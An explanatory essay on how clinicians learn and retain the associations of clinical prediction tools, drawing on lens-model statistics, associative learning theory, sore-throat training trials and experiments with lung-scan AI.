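# How clinicians learn a prediction tool's associations and carry them into their own judgement

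## What it means to learn a tool's mapping

A clinical prediction tool is a computer program that takes information about a patient and estimates the chance of some outcome, such as the patient deteriorating overnight or a nodule on a lung scan being malignant. Hospitals install these tools to inform the decision at hand, but a clinician who works with one for months also sees which patients get high numbers and which get low ones, and may learn the pattern well enough to reproduce it without the tool. In the past few years, a small number of researchers have begun to study this side effect, asking whether clinicians adopt a tool's associations, how long they keep them, and whether this helps or harms patients.

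### A rule from inputs to a risk

The tool contains a prediction model, which is a rule for calculating a risk from inputs. Developers build it from past cases. Each case has a set of features (age, vital signs, blood results, the pixels of a scan) and a label, which is the recorded diagnosis or outcome. The developers adjust the rule until it predicts the labels from the features as well as it can. The model's *mapping* is the relation between inputs and predicted outcome that the finished model applies, whether or not anyone has written it down. A model with three inputs may have a mapping that fits on one line, while the mapping of a neural network that reads CT scans is spread over millions of numbers, too many for anyone to recite.

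A tool's mapping summarises the records it was fitted to. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an explainer for clinicians, warns that the labels in such records often reflect what doctors did, which may differ from what was best. If physicians mostly prescribed one antibiotic for pneumonia, a model fitted to their charts will reproduce that habit even where another drug worked better, and anyone who learns the mapping from the tool will learn the habit too.

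Clinicians usually see a tool's *signals* rather than the mapping itself. Signals are the pieces of information the tool shows them, such as a highlighted vital sign, an image feature or a risk score. In the interviews behind *What Clinicians Want* (2019), clinicians said they need to know which features lie behind a prediction so that they can justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Three intensive-care clinicians and one emergency clinician asked for "the variables that have derived the decision of the model".

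Some signals are much easier to learn from than others. It helps if the model relies on few inputs, so that one of them accounts for most of the change in predicted risk. The effect should also have a consistent direction. Faster breathing nearly always means more danger, whereas body temperature is harder to learn from because high and low readings are both bad. The user must also be able to observe the input herself, for example by counting breaths with a watch, so that she can still apply what she learned when the risk score is unavailable.

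### A nurse and a breathing rate

Take an invented example. A ward installs a tool that estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The model uses breathing rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate, and the screen shows breathing rate beside the risk because breathing rate moves the risk most. For a patient whose other two readings are normal, the model computes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −8 + 0.25 × (breaths per minute)

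where p is the risk. At 16 breaths a minute this gives about 2 per cent, at 24 about 12 per cent, at 28 about 27 per cent and at 32 an even chance. Every four extra breaths multiply the odds by about 2.7.

The nurse sees only a pair of numbers for each patient, never this formula. After two hundred patients, she works a night on another ward that doesn't have the tool. She counts 28 breaths a minute in a new patient and thinks his risk is about one in four. She now has an *absorbed association*, a link between a signal and an outcome that a clinician has learned from a tool and applies without it.

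Her version is cruder than the model's because she considers only the man's breathing, whereas the model would have raised his risk further if his oxygen saturation had been low. Back on the first ward, she may also add her own estimate to the tool's, which would count a patient's breathing twice, since the tool's estimate already includes it.

### What it is easily confused with

Suppose instead that the tool's sensor fails, the screen shows 3 per cent for a patient who is plainly gasping, and the nurse walks on. She has shown *automation bias*, which means following a tool's wrong advice while it is on the screen. She could make this mistake without having learned anything from the tool.

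Learning a tool's criteria and deferring to it uncritically are hard to distinguish in records of everyday practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 chest scans that 389 radiologists read over twelve years, before and after their hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. In the first year with the AI, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged. Later they rejected fewer, a drop that, according to the paper, "could reflect learning or automation bias". Radiologists would agree with the AI more often if they had absorbed its criteria, stopped looking closely, or simply found out that it is usually right.

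*Deskilling* is the loss of a clinician's skill through relying on a tool. A nurse who used to notice grey skin and confusion may stop noticing them. She may also learn to judge risk from breathing rate, which is a gain rather than a loss, whether or not it improves her judgement. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from two related problems, using a scheme it credits to Berzin and Topol. In never-skilling, a trainee fails to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it. In mis-skilling, someone learns a distorted skill from faulty output, which overlaps with absorption whenever the tool's mapping is wrong. The narrower term *bias transmission* means repeating a tool's systematic error after the tool has gone, and it is the clearest harmful case of an absorbed association.

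A hospital could also print the breathing-rate rule on a card and teach it. The nurse would then know that she was using a rule and where it came from, and her managers could replace the card when the evidence changed. If she absorbs the association from the tool instead, she has no stated rule or date to refer to, and she may mistake it for clinical experience. It can even override what she was taught, as happened with medical students in an experiment described below.

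Users also learn about the tool itself: when it tends to fail, which patients it handles badly, and how its output responds to a change of input. Some test this deliberately. A clinician in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* described entering an age of 70 for a vigorous 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient would respond to treatment. Knowing when to trust a tool is a separate skill, useful only when the tool is available. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it separately in trainees learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, by counting how often they departed from the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Trainees who had already seen AI output in their training departed from correct verdicts in 15.5 per cent of cases, against 22.8 per cent for those who had not. On wrong verdicts, at the standard cut-off, the groups did not differ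 detectably. Learning about the tool still overlaps with learning its mapping, because changing one input and watching the output is about the quickest way to learn a mapping.

### The test: new cases, tool off

*Unaided performance*, or how well a clinician judges new cases with the tool switched off, distinguishes absorption from most of these. Researchers measure it with a *withdrawal test*, which compares judgement before, during and after access to a tool, or compares people who had the tool with people who did not. A test for absorption needs to be fairly strict, with new cases, no tool, and a comparison group that never had the tool.

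Testing clinicians with the tool off means they cannot follow its advice or decide whether to trust it, and using new cases rules out memory of particular patients. The comparison group matters because people change anyway. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) express the effect of interest as X(Γ) − X(Γᶜ), where X is what a person carries forward (competence, habits, biases), Γ is a history of working with an AI and Γᶜ is a comparison history. They compare two histories because practice, fatigue, forgetting and feedback alter people under both. They also warn that a person who does worse once the tool is gone may have lost no skill and may only be missing a useful resource, as most people are without a calculator.

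The best-known clinical case is that of Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. She reads kidney ultrasounds of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling that can signal a blocked urinary tract. She also oversaw an AI model that graded the same images, and according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she found over time that she could anticipate its grades. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The hospital attributes her improved reading of the ultrasounds directly to the model. It may be right, but three years of practice would change most clinicians' referrals, and nobody tracked a similar clinician who had never seen the model's output.

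It is possible to find such a clinician. The model was then in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on current patients without using it to guide their care. In an earlier silent trial of the same hydronephrosis model, from August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the predictions and kept the clinical team blind to them, as *The silent trial* describes. Clinicians blinded this way could serve as the comparison group.

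In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) taught 86 medical students an explicit rule for diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Whichever colour was in the majority decided the diagnosis. Half the students then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 and always wrong on the ten with 40 per cent dark cells. The other half worked alone. Neither group was told whether its answers were right. Then everyone classified 25 new samples without help. On those with 40 per cent dark cells, students who had worked with the AI erred 26 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent.

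Stronger evidence comes from five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind neither the students nor the AI had classified before. The rule gives no answer for them. The AI group put them in the category of the AI's error 76 per cent of the time, and the control group did so 39 per cent of the time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one shift could explain the whole pattern. If a student had moved the dividing line from half dark cells to somewhat under 40 per cent, both the 40-per-cent samples and the even ones would fall in that category. A general loss of skill would have spread errors across all the samples. Instead, the errors matched the AI's mapping, and the AI group did slightly better than the controls on the remaining samples.

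So the pattern of answers matters as much as the score. A ward could test the hypothetical nurse the same way, with written cases that differ only in breathing rate. If her estimates rise with breathing rate more steeply than those of nurses who never used the tool, and follow the model's curve, she has learned the tool's mapping.

A study by He and colleagues ran the test with mostly accurate AI output. Trainees who saw the AI's annotations on ten practice cases later classified new scans unaided with 71.0 per cent accuracy, against 67.8 per cent for trainees who had never had the AI. They propose that people learn an "input-output mapping" when they can see the relevant features and the prediction together, and that a program that gives them a finished answer can prevent this. The only output Vicente's students received was the word "positive" or "negative", and they still picked up a criterion.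 This is compatible with He and colleagues' explanation, because the students could see the tissue beside the label.

Errors that persist just after the tool is turned off are hard to interpret. The person may have learned a new criterion, or may need time to start paying full attention again. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, offered both explanations for their own results. In one of their experiments, errors fell once the AI was off, but not to the level of the control group. In the next, they did not fall significantly. A test a week later would distinguish the two explanations better than one in the same session.

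People do not always learn from exposure to a tool. In the experiments of *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who received a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions about nutrition but learned nothing. People who received only the explanation and had to reach the answer themselves did learn. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied physicians some of whose patients had used an AI chatbot, and found no change in how the physicians treated their other patients, either during the experiment or after it. These physicians met the AI only through their patients, though, which is weaker exposure than seeing two hundred pairs of numbers on a screen.

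### Why the tool's off switch is not enough

Clinicians can retain an association they learned from a tool even when they no longer have the tool, and this can be useful. The hypothetical nurse would still have a usable sense of which patients are in danger during a power cut, or on a ward that could never afford the software.

Withdrawing the tool also doesn't remove the association from a clinician who has learned it. Suppose the developers discover that their label for "deterioration" actually recorded transfer to intensive care, and that doctors on the original wards transferred fast breathers promptly and drowsy patients late. They can refit the model in an afternoon, but the nurse has already learned from her two hundred pairs, and no log records that she did. She goes on underrating the risk to drowsy patients, even though the corrected tool now rates it higher.

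People who work with these systems had noticed the problem before anyone measured it. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports a workshop discussion in which participants described it without supporting data. One observed that nurses and doctors who come to trust a tool build its recommendations into their daily judgements. Another concluded that an update that makes the model more accurate can still worsen overall performance, because the model no longer behaves as its users expect.

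### A phenomenon without a settled name

Researchers have not agreed on what to call this learning. Rickard's colleagues proposed "induced belief revision" in *When the Model Trains You*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024 (Medical Xpress, 2024). They split it into a data-induced form, which comes from collecting and labelling cases, and a model-induced form, which comes from watching a model's inputs and outputs. Vicente and Matute used "inheritance" in 2023, "transmission" with colleagues in 2025, and "acquisition" in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). Other terms include "trainer effect" (He and colleagues), "incidental learning" (the nutrition experiments) and "residual human states" (Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues), which also covers motivation and reliance. The terms are not synonyms, and Vicente and colleagues, for instance, explicitly distinguish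 bias transmission from induced belief revision. A search for any one term will miss most of the others.

The direct evidence, like the vocabulary, is recent. In 2023 Vicente and Matute wrote that, to their knowledge, no empirical study had yet shown people inheriting an AI's bias, and two years later Vicente and colleagues still called the research limited. Much of it comes from students and online volunteers working on simulated cases. Research on how people learn to weigh cues is decades older. Its lens model compares how a person uses cues with how well those cues predict the outcome, and can be applied to a nurse's use of breathing rate.

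## How people learn to weigh cues

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on how people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues, which they call cues. A *cue weight* is how strongly one cue affects a person's judgement. The nurse in the example above learned on her ward to give breathing rate a heavy weight. The experiments give some idea of how easily people learn such a weight, and of what they may miss while learning it.

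### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens made of cues. A nurse predicting whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow relies on cues she can observe today, such as breathing, pulse and skin colour. Each cue has some relation to what will happen and some influence on her prediction. Her accuracy depends on how well the cues' influence on her prediction matches their relation to the outcome.

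In 1964 a group of psychologists, Kenneth Hammond among them, turned this picture into statistics. A researcher takes a batch of patients and fits two linear regressions to the same cues. One predicts what happened to the patients, and the other predicts the nurse's estimates. The coefficients in the second regression are her cue weights. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting "lens model equation" as

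r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

where

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between her estimates and the actual outcomes;
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and what the first regression predicts from the cues;
- R_s is her consistency, the correlation between her estimates and what the second regression predicts from the cues (it is low if she would give the same patient 20 per cent today and 40 per cent tomorrow);
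- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, which reaches 1 when her weights are in the same proportions as the best ones;
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when she notices something real that is missing from the list of cues, or uses a listed cue in a valid but curved way.

Suppose that R_e is 0.8 and C is 0. A nurse with a G of 0.5 and an R_s of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. If training raises her G to 0.9 and her R_s to 0.8, her accuracy rises to 0.58. Improving only her weights (G) would have raised it to 0.43, and improving only her consistency (R_s) would have raised it to 0.32. With C at 0, nobody's accuracy on these patients can exceed 0.8.

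By the same arithmetic, a faulty tool could make a clinician less accurate in a way that is hard to spot. Suppose a nurse starts with good weights that she applies erratically (G 0.9, R_s 0.6), and a tool with a poor mapping teaches her worse weights that she applies steadily (G 0.5, R_s 0.9). Her accuracy falls from 0.43 to 0.36, but her colleagues see her become more consistent.

Researchers can also calculate G with the tool's prediction in place of the patient's outcome. G then measures how closely a clinician's weights match the tool's mapping. If it is higher for former users than for colleagues who never had the tool, the former users have learned some of the tool's associations. Researchers can use the ordinary G, calculated against outcomes, to check whether this learning improved how the former users weigh cues.

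R_e depends on the patients, not the clinician, so a fair comparison between clinicians has to allow for it. The Brunswik Society (2022), an association of researchers in this tradition, cites a 1991 study by Tape, Heckerling and colleagues of physicians diagnosing pneumonia in three US states. The study showed the importance of examining the predictability of the disease and the validity of each cue, because equally skilled physicians can differ in accuracy when one group's patients are harder to diagnose.

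Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements, from weather forecasts to hiring. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has 249 tasks.) Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and the predictability of the environment 0.79. People are therefore fairly good at weighing cues, though these figures are averages of group averages and hide the differences between individuals.

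Much of the shortfall came from inconsistency. Replacing each person with a regression fitted to their own judgements would raise mean accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. Among experts the gain nearly disappeared (0.51 against 0.49), and their C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, probably because they were using information the researchers had not listed. On the nurse's ward, that information would be the grey skin and the confusion, and the nurse could not learn about either from a tool with three inputs.

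### Few cues and straight lines

People match an environment better when it has few cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the mean matching index (G) was 0.88 for tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 for tasks with more. Accuracy was 0.63 with two cues and 0.51 with more than three. Consistency did not depend on the number of cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that people were most accurate (0.66) when all the cues deserved equal weight, and least accurate (0.51) when the weights were so uneven that each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Both matching and consistency were lower in the uneven tasks. This casts some doubt on the idea that a mapping with a single dominant input is the easiest to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that people start with a simplified view in which cues count about equally, and need a lot of practice to move away from it. A nurse might therefore take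 years to learn from experience alone that breathing rate matters much more than the other readings, but she can learn it on her first day from a screen that shows breathing rate beside the risk.

How easily people learn a cue also depends on the shape of its relation to the outcome. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, argued in *Hypotheses about Relations between Scaled Variables in the Learning of Probabilistic Inference Tasks* (1974) that people learn by testing a small set of possible rules, starting with the most familiar. In his account, they try a rising straight line first, then a falling one, then a hump, and finally a U. Risk rises with breathing rate and falls as oxygen saturation rises. For body temperature the relation is a U, because risk is higher at both extremes. Someone who watches a tool respond to temperature may well learn only that fever raises risk, and underrate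 the risk in a patient who is too cold.

Real patients' cues overlap, unlike those in most laboratory tasks. On a ward, a patient who breathes fast usually has a fast pulse as well. Karelaia and Hogarth measured skill as G·R_s, which leaves out the predictability of the environment. Where cues overlapped heavily, mean skill was 0.46 in tasks that gave people no chance to learn and 0.83 in tasks that did. Where cues were independent, the opportunity to learn made no difference. Each heavy-overlap figure comes from only a dozen or so tasks, and the two figures come from different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain part of the gap. Still, learning was also stronger in field studies than in laboratories (0.81 against 0.70).

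People also seemed to learn more when they had to work out the value of a cue themselves than when the experimenter supplied it. Their skill rose by 0.47 when they worked it out and by 0.17 when they were given it. But only 13 tasks required people to work out the value, and their starting skill on those tasks was 0.08, against 0.56 on the others, which left far more room to improve. The advantage persisted when Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for starting skill, but not in every version of the analysis. If it applies to clinicians, a nurse who counts breaths with her watch would learn more than one who reads the number off a monitor.

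### Right answers and cue weights

*Outcome feedback* means being told the right answer after making a judgement. Clinical experience consists largely of this feedback, and medical teachers have put a lot of faith in it. *Generating pre-test probabilities* quotes a prominent textbook's reassurance that experienced clinicians give much narrower ranges for the probability of familiar disorders, and points out that nobody had rigorously tested the claim.

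In experiments, outcome feedback helps people with simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but does little for them in complex and uncertain ones. Brehmer stated this conclusion in the title of a 1980 paper, *In One Word: Not from Experience*. A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a patient with a 12 per cent risk deteriorates, the nurse's low estimate may have been sound, but it will feel like a mistake, and she may change a good rule because of it. Hammond and colleagues found in 1973 that outcome feedback could even hold learning back.

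People can also learn to weigh cues by being shown the weights. In *Differential Feedback in Two Multiple-Cue Probability Learning Tasks* (1965), Todd and Hammond showed some people how strongly each cue went with the outcome and with their own judgements. These people became more accurate than those who only heard the right answer after each case. Such feedback can include information about the task (how each cue relates to the outcome), about the learner's own thinking (how much weight she gives each cue), and about how well the two fit. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, describes a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that separated these three kinds of information. The review concluded that information about the task accounted for most of the benefit.

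Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of studies, but their averages need careful interpretation. The table shows skill (G·R_s) at the start of practice and how much it improved by the end.

| What learners received | Tasks | Skill at the start | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Right answers | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Their own cue weights | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
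| The true cue weights | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who saw the true weights improved the most, but they also started lowest. Adding the two columns shows that every group finished between about 0.70 and 0.77. The evidence for showing people the weights therefore comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions, which adjust for starting level. In these, people who saw the weights had an advantage of about 0.1 in skill but no detectable advantage in accuracy itself. Showing people the right answers or their own weights had no detectable benefit. People also improved without any feedback, which may be because practice can make someone's judgements more consistent even if it teaches them nothing new about the cues.

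Feedback can also make performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from research on feedback of all kinds. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions reduced it.

As feedback, a risk score falls somewhere between giving people the right answers and telling them the cue weights. It is available immediately for every patient, whereas outcomes come late or never. It is also less noisy than outcomes, because the model gives the same number for the same inputs, and a signal printed beside the score hints at the weights. The lower noise may matter less than expected, since people in Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks matched predictable and unpredictable environments equally well (the correlation between predictability, R_e, and matching, G, was −0.01). If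 so, people learn from a tool mainly because its feedback is prompt and it points to the cue. The trainees who learned from annotated lung scans in He and colleagues' experiment had both advantages, while the students who picked up a simulated AI's hidden criterion had only prompt feedback.

### Why a prominent signal can hide a faint one

The lens model describes the weights a person ends up with and leaves open how she got them. The best-known account of the process comes from research on animal conditioning. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that after each experience the strength of every cue that was present changes by

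ΔV_i = α_i·β·(λ − ΣV)

Here V_i is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, α_i is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, usually 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so it represents how strongly the learner already expected the outcome. The term in brackets is therefore her surprise, and she learns nothing when it is zero.

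All the cues present share the same surprise, so the more strength one gains, the less the others can gain. Suppose the tool highlights a fast breathing rate (salience 0.4) in patients whose skin has turned faintly grey (salience 0.1), that these patients always deteriorate, and that β and λ are both 1. After the first patient, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.1. This halves the surprise, so the second patient adds only 0.2 and 0.05, and the third 0.1 and 0.025. The strengths settle at 0.8 for breathing rate and 0.2 for grey skin, the same four-to-one ratio as their salience.

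This is *overshadowing*, in which a noticeable cue reduces what people learn about a fainter one that accompanies it. If the nurse had seen grey skin without the highlighted number, the sign's strength would have climbed slowly to 1. After learning with the tool, she is only a fifth as alarmed as she should be by a grey patient whose breathing is normal. In principle she could relearn the sign. By the same formula, its strength would reach 0.9 after she had seen about 20 grey patients with normal breathing deteriorate, but she would have underestimated the danger to many of them.

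The final split of 0.8 and 0.2 holds only if the two cues always appear together. If they often appear separately, the rule moves each weight towards the cue's actual predictive value, whatever its salience. Overshadowing should therefore be worst for bedside signs that nearly always accompany the displayed signal. The order of learning also matters. A nurse who had learned the full meaning of grey skin before the tool arrived would not be surprised when these patients deteriorated, and so would learn nothing about breathing rate from them. This effect, called blocking, implies that beginners would learn more from a tool than experienced clinicians would.

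Human judgement partly follows learning rules of the Rescorla–Wagner type. In *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (1988), Gluck and Bower had volunteers diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms and told them the correct disease each time. One symptom pointed equally to a rare disease and a common one, yet the volunteers thought it favoured the rare one. These rules make the same error because they weight each symptom by how well it predicts a disease compared with the other symptoms present.

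Other results don't fit the original rule. It adjusts only the cues that are present, but in *Forward and Backward Blocking in Human Contingency Judgement* (1985), Shanks found that people change their minds about an absent cue when they later learn that its companion was enough to produce the outcome by itself. People also reason about causes. In *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning within Causal Models* (1992), Waldmann and Holyoak found that cues competed when volunteers thought of them as causes of the outcome, but not when they thought of the same cues as its effects. Grey skin and fast breathing are effects of illness, so overshadowing might be weaker at the bedside than the formula implies. However, Shanks and López reported competition in both arrangements in *Causal Order Does Not Affect Cue Selection in Human Associative Learning* (1996), and whether causal order matters remains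 in dispute.

The rule also overstates how well people learn from experience. Given enough cases and a slow enough learning rate, it gets close to the best linear weights from outcomes alone, which people facing many uncertain cues mostly fail to do. The experiments also didn't involve clinicians with a risk tool. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are best read as showing the direction of the effect. To measure its size, a hospital would have to test its own staff on patients who have the faint sign but not the displayed one.

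### Teaching physicians a sore-throat model

Three American physicians, Robert Wigton, Roy Poses and Randall Cebul, tried to teach clinicians a model's associations deliberately, long before hospitals worried about clinicians absorbing them by accident. They chose sore throats. Most are viral, and the case for antibiotics is strongest when the cause is group A streptococcus, which a laboratory can confirm by culturing a throat swab. Until the result comes back, a doctor has to estimate the probability of strep from signs such as fever, pus on the tonsils, tender neck glands and the absence of a cough.

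The abstract of an NIH (1985) grant to the University of Pennsylvania describes the method. A physician sat at a microcomputer, read a simulated case and estimated the probability of disease. The program then showed the probability from a validated statistical model. After a series of cases, a graph compared the physician's cue weights with the model's. This is close to what happens on the nurse's ward, except that the ward has no such graph and the physicians knew they were there to learn.

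Wigton, Poses and colleagues (1990), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, tried the training on 11 experienced physicians in student health services. The physicians attended an hour's lecture, had three sessions with the computer, and received monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that came back positive. They became better at predicting which simulated patients would have a positive culture. Poses (1992), in *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, studied 14 experienced physicians and judged the combined method promising.

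*You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) reports a more demanding test, on real patients. It used records from a controlled trial at two university health services, in which physicians in Pennsylvania received the training and physicians in Nebraska received a standard lecture. Both groups recorded their findings, probability estimates and treatment for successive patients before and after the training or lecture. The Pennsylvania physicians overestimated the probability of strep much less after the training, while the Nebraska physicians' estimates hardly changed.

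So physicians carried something from a computer model into the examination room, but it is less clear what. The training combined the model with other components, and the monthly reports could have produced much of the effect without it. A doctor who learns that few cultures are positive can lower every estimate by 20 points without changing how she weighs the cues. The lens model equation would not detect this change, because lowering all the estimates by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Only estimates that varied with fever or tonsillar pus in the same way as the model's would show that the physicians had learned its weights.

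### Better estimates, the same prescriptions

The physicians in Pennsylvania did not prescribe antibiotics less often after the training. They prescribed them to 100 of 290 patients (34.5 per cent) before it and 90 of 225 (40 per cent) afterwards. A rough calculation from these counts puts the change between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise of 14, but the true uncertainty is greater because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment. A small reduction is possible, but the data give little support for a large one. Differences between doctors did not shrink, and the relation between patients' signs and their treatment stayed much the same.

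One possible explanation is that a changed estimate alters treatment only if it crosses the doctor's threshold for prescribing. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever she puts the chance of strep above 20 per cent will treat a patient she rates at 60 per cent, and will still treat him if training lowers her estimate to 30. She may also move the threshold without noticing, if her sense of which patients need antibiotics was never really based on a number.

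Doctors also consider more than the probability of infection. For *Clinical judgement and antibiotic use in general practice*, Howie (1976) posted illustrated booklets about 16 patients with sore throats to 1,000 general practitioners and got 634 replies. The physical findings were standard, but the social and psychological details varied and significantly affected the doctors' decisions about antibiotics. A program that only corrects how doctors weigh physical signs, such as swollen glands, doesn't address the influence of these details.

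In *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007) later proposed that doctors overprescribe antibiotics because they overrate the benefit and underrate the harm, and planned a survey to test this alternative explanation. If they are right, the training corrected the wrong estimate, since a doctor who knows that strep is unlikely may still think that a prescription can only help.

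McIsaac and Butler's *Does clinical error contribute to unnecessary antibiotic use?* provides evidence on the other side. Family physicians estimated the probability of strep in 517 patients, and two thirds of the antibiotics they prescribed went to patients whose cultures were negative. The physicians overestimated the probability by 33.2 per cent on average in those cases, compared with 6.9 per cent in other cases. The link is strong, but it could run in either direction, because a doctor who has already decided to prescribe may give a higher estimate to match.

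Written cases also show a close link between doctors' probability estimates and their treatment decisions. In the sore-throat cases of *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, an online study of general practitioners, all 70 decisions to start treatment came with a high estimate of the probability of strep. Doctors who gave low or medium estimates treated the symptoms or ordered a test. Those who gave high estimates still ordered a further test more than twice as often as they started treatment. At least on paper, then, these doctors treated a high probability as necessary for prescribing, but not sufficient. However, they had no patient asking them for antibiotics, and nobody had just retrained their estimates.

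Doctors have changed their prescribing when a prediction rule appeared on the screen as they were deciding. McGinn and colleagues (2013) built rules for strep throat and pneumonia into an outpatient record system, as described in the Northwell Health trial registration. According to *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a systematic review, 29.2 per cent of patients in the group with the rules received antibiotics, compared with 38.4 per cent in the control group. Those doctors could see the rule when they prescribed, whereas the Pennsylvania physicians had to rely on memory.

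## Experiments on learning from accurate AI output

The physicians in the sore-throat studies received teaching and reports as well as the model's probabilities, but a clinician on an ordinary ward has little more than the tool's output. The main question for hospitals is therefore whether clinicians can learn a tool's associations from its output alone. Two groups of researchers have tested this on medical students.

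### Lung scans read with and without an AI

He and colleagues ran two field experiments on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, with 576 medical students in total. Much of the difficulty is in judging nodules, small rounded spots in the lung that are usually harmless but occasionally cancerous.

In the first experiment, He and colleagues gave 336 students the AI during training only, while diagnosing cases afterwards only, at both stages or at neither. This design separates two ways in which an AI can raise a student's score. It can supply answers during the diagnosis, or it can teach the student to read scans differently.

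The evidence of learning in He and colleagues' experiment comes from students who had the AI only in training. Working alone on new scans, they did 3.2 percentage points better than students who never had it. Students who had the AI in both training and testing were the most accurate, but their result combines any learning with the AI's help during the test.

That difference amounts to one more correct diagnosis in about 31 scans, or a tenth fewer errors. The gain is small, but it came from only ten annotated cases. The nurse in the invented example saw two hundred pairs of breathing rates and risks. Learning slows as a person's expectations get closer to what she sees, so the nurse's gain would not be twenty times as large, but clinicians could probably learn more from months of use than from ten cases.

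An earlier version of the paper also reports a gain of 9.9 points on later unaided cases for students who had the AI while diagnosing. This is closer to hospital practice, where clinicians encounter a tool during their work rather than in a lesson. The gain is roughly threefold that from training with the AI, but this is weak evidence that working with an AI teaches more, because the two groups used it at different stages and may have seen different numbers of cases with it. Still, the result does not support the common worry that people who rely on an AI during a task will always do worse without it.

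### A nodule and a number

If an annotated scan names the features that make a nodule suspicious, such as a ragged edge, a student may improve because she has read a list of warning signs, which a textbook could also have given her. Her improvement would then be weak evidence about whether people learn associations from a tool that doesn't state them.

The second experiment, with 240 students, included a reduced display that showed the nodule and its probability of malignancy without naming any features. A student who sees 85 per cent beside one nodule and 10 per cent beside another has to work out what distinguishes them. She might notice the edge, the size or the density, or form an impression that she could not put into words. The earlier version of the paper reports a gain of 5.3 points from this reduced display in training.

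Of these tests, this one is closest to the nurse's ward, where the screen shows a risk but not the formula. If people learn from the reduced display, a hospital cannot prevent that learning just by leaving explanations off the screen.

The gain of 5.3 points is larger than the 3.2-point gain in the first experiment, but the figures come from different experiments with different students, so they don't show that students learn more from less information. Comparisons of explanation formats within one experiment, covered in the next section, are better evidence.

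Even a reduced display could improve a student's accuracy without teaching her which nodules are dangerous. It shows her where to look, and a beginner may miss a cancer because she never noticed the nodule. She could also learn from the numbers roughly how common cancer is among these nodules, and become more or less willing to call any nodule malignant.

A study could distinguish these explanations by adding two groups of students. One group would see the nodules marked without any probabilities, so they could learn only where to look. The other would see the nodules with the same set of probabilities shuffled among them, so they could learn how common high probabilities are but not which nodules have them. If students who saw each nodule with its own probability did better than both groups, they would have learned at least part of how the probabilities relate to the nodules.

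### What an average gain can hide

A student who learns an accurate AI's mapping should also learn some of its mistakes. The results of He and colleagues on wrong verdicts, described earlier, are only indirect evidence on this, because they concern deference to an AI whose verdict is still on the screen. One could test whether students had learned the AI's errors by examining their unaided answers on the scans that the AI gets wrong.

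A rough calculation shows why average accuracy can't settle the matter. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of scans, and students who never had it are right on 67.8 per cent, whether or not the AI is. Suppose also that training leads a student to give the AI's answer on a random share w of new scans, and to judge the rest as before. Her accuracy becomes

0.678 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w

A gain of 3.2 points requires w to be about 0.14. Her accuracy then rises from 67.8 to about 72 per cent on scans that the AI gets right, but falls by ten points, to about 58 per cent, on scans that it gets wrong. The loss hardly shows in her average because the AI gets only one scan in ten wrong.

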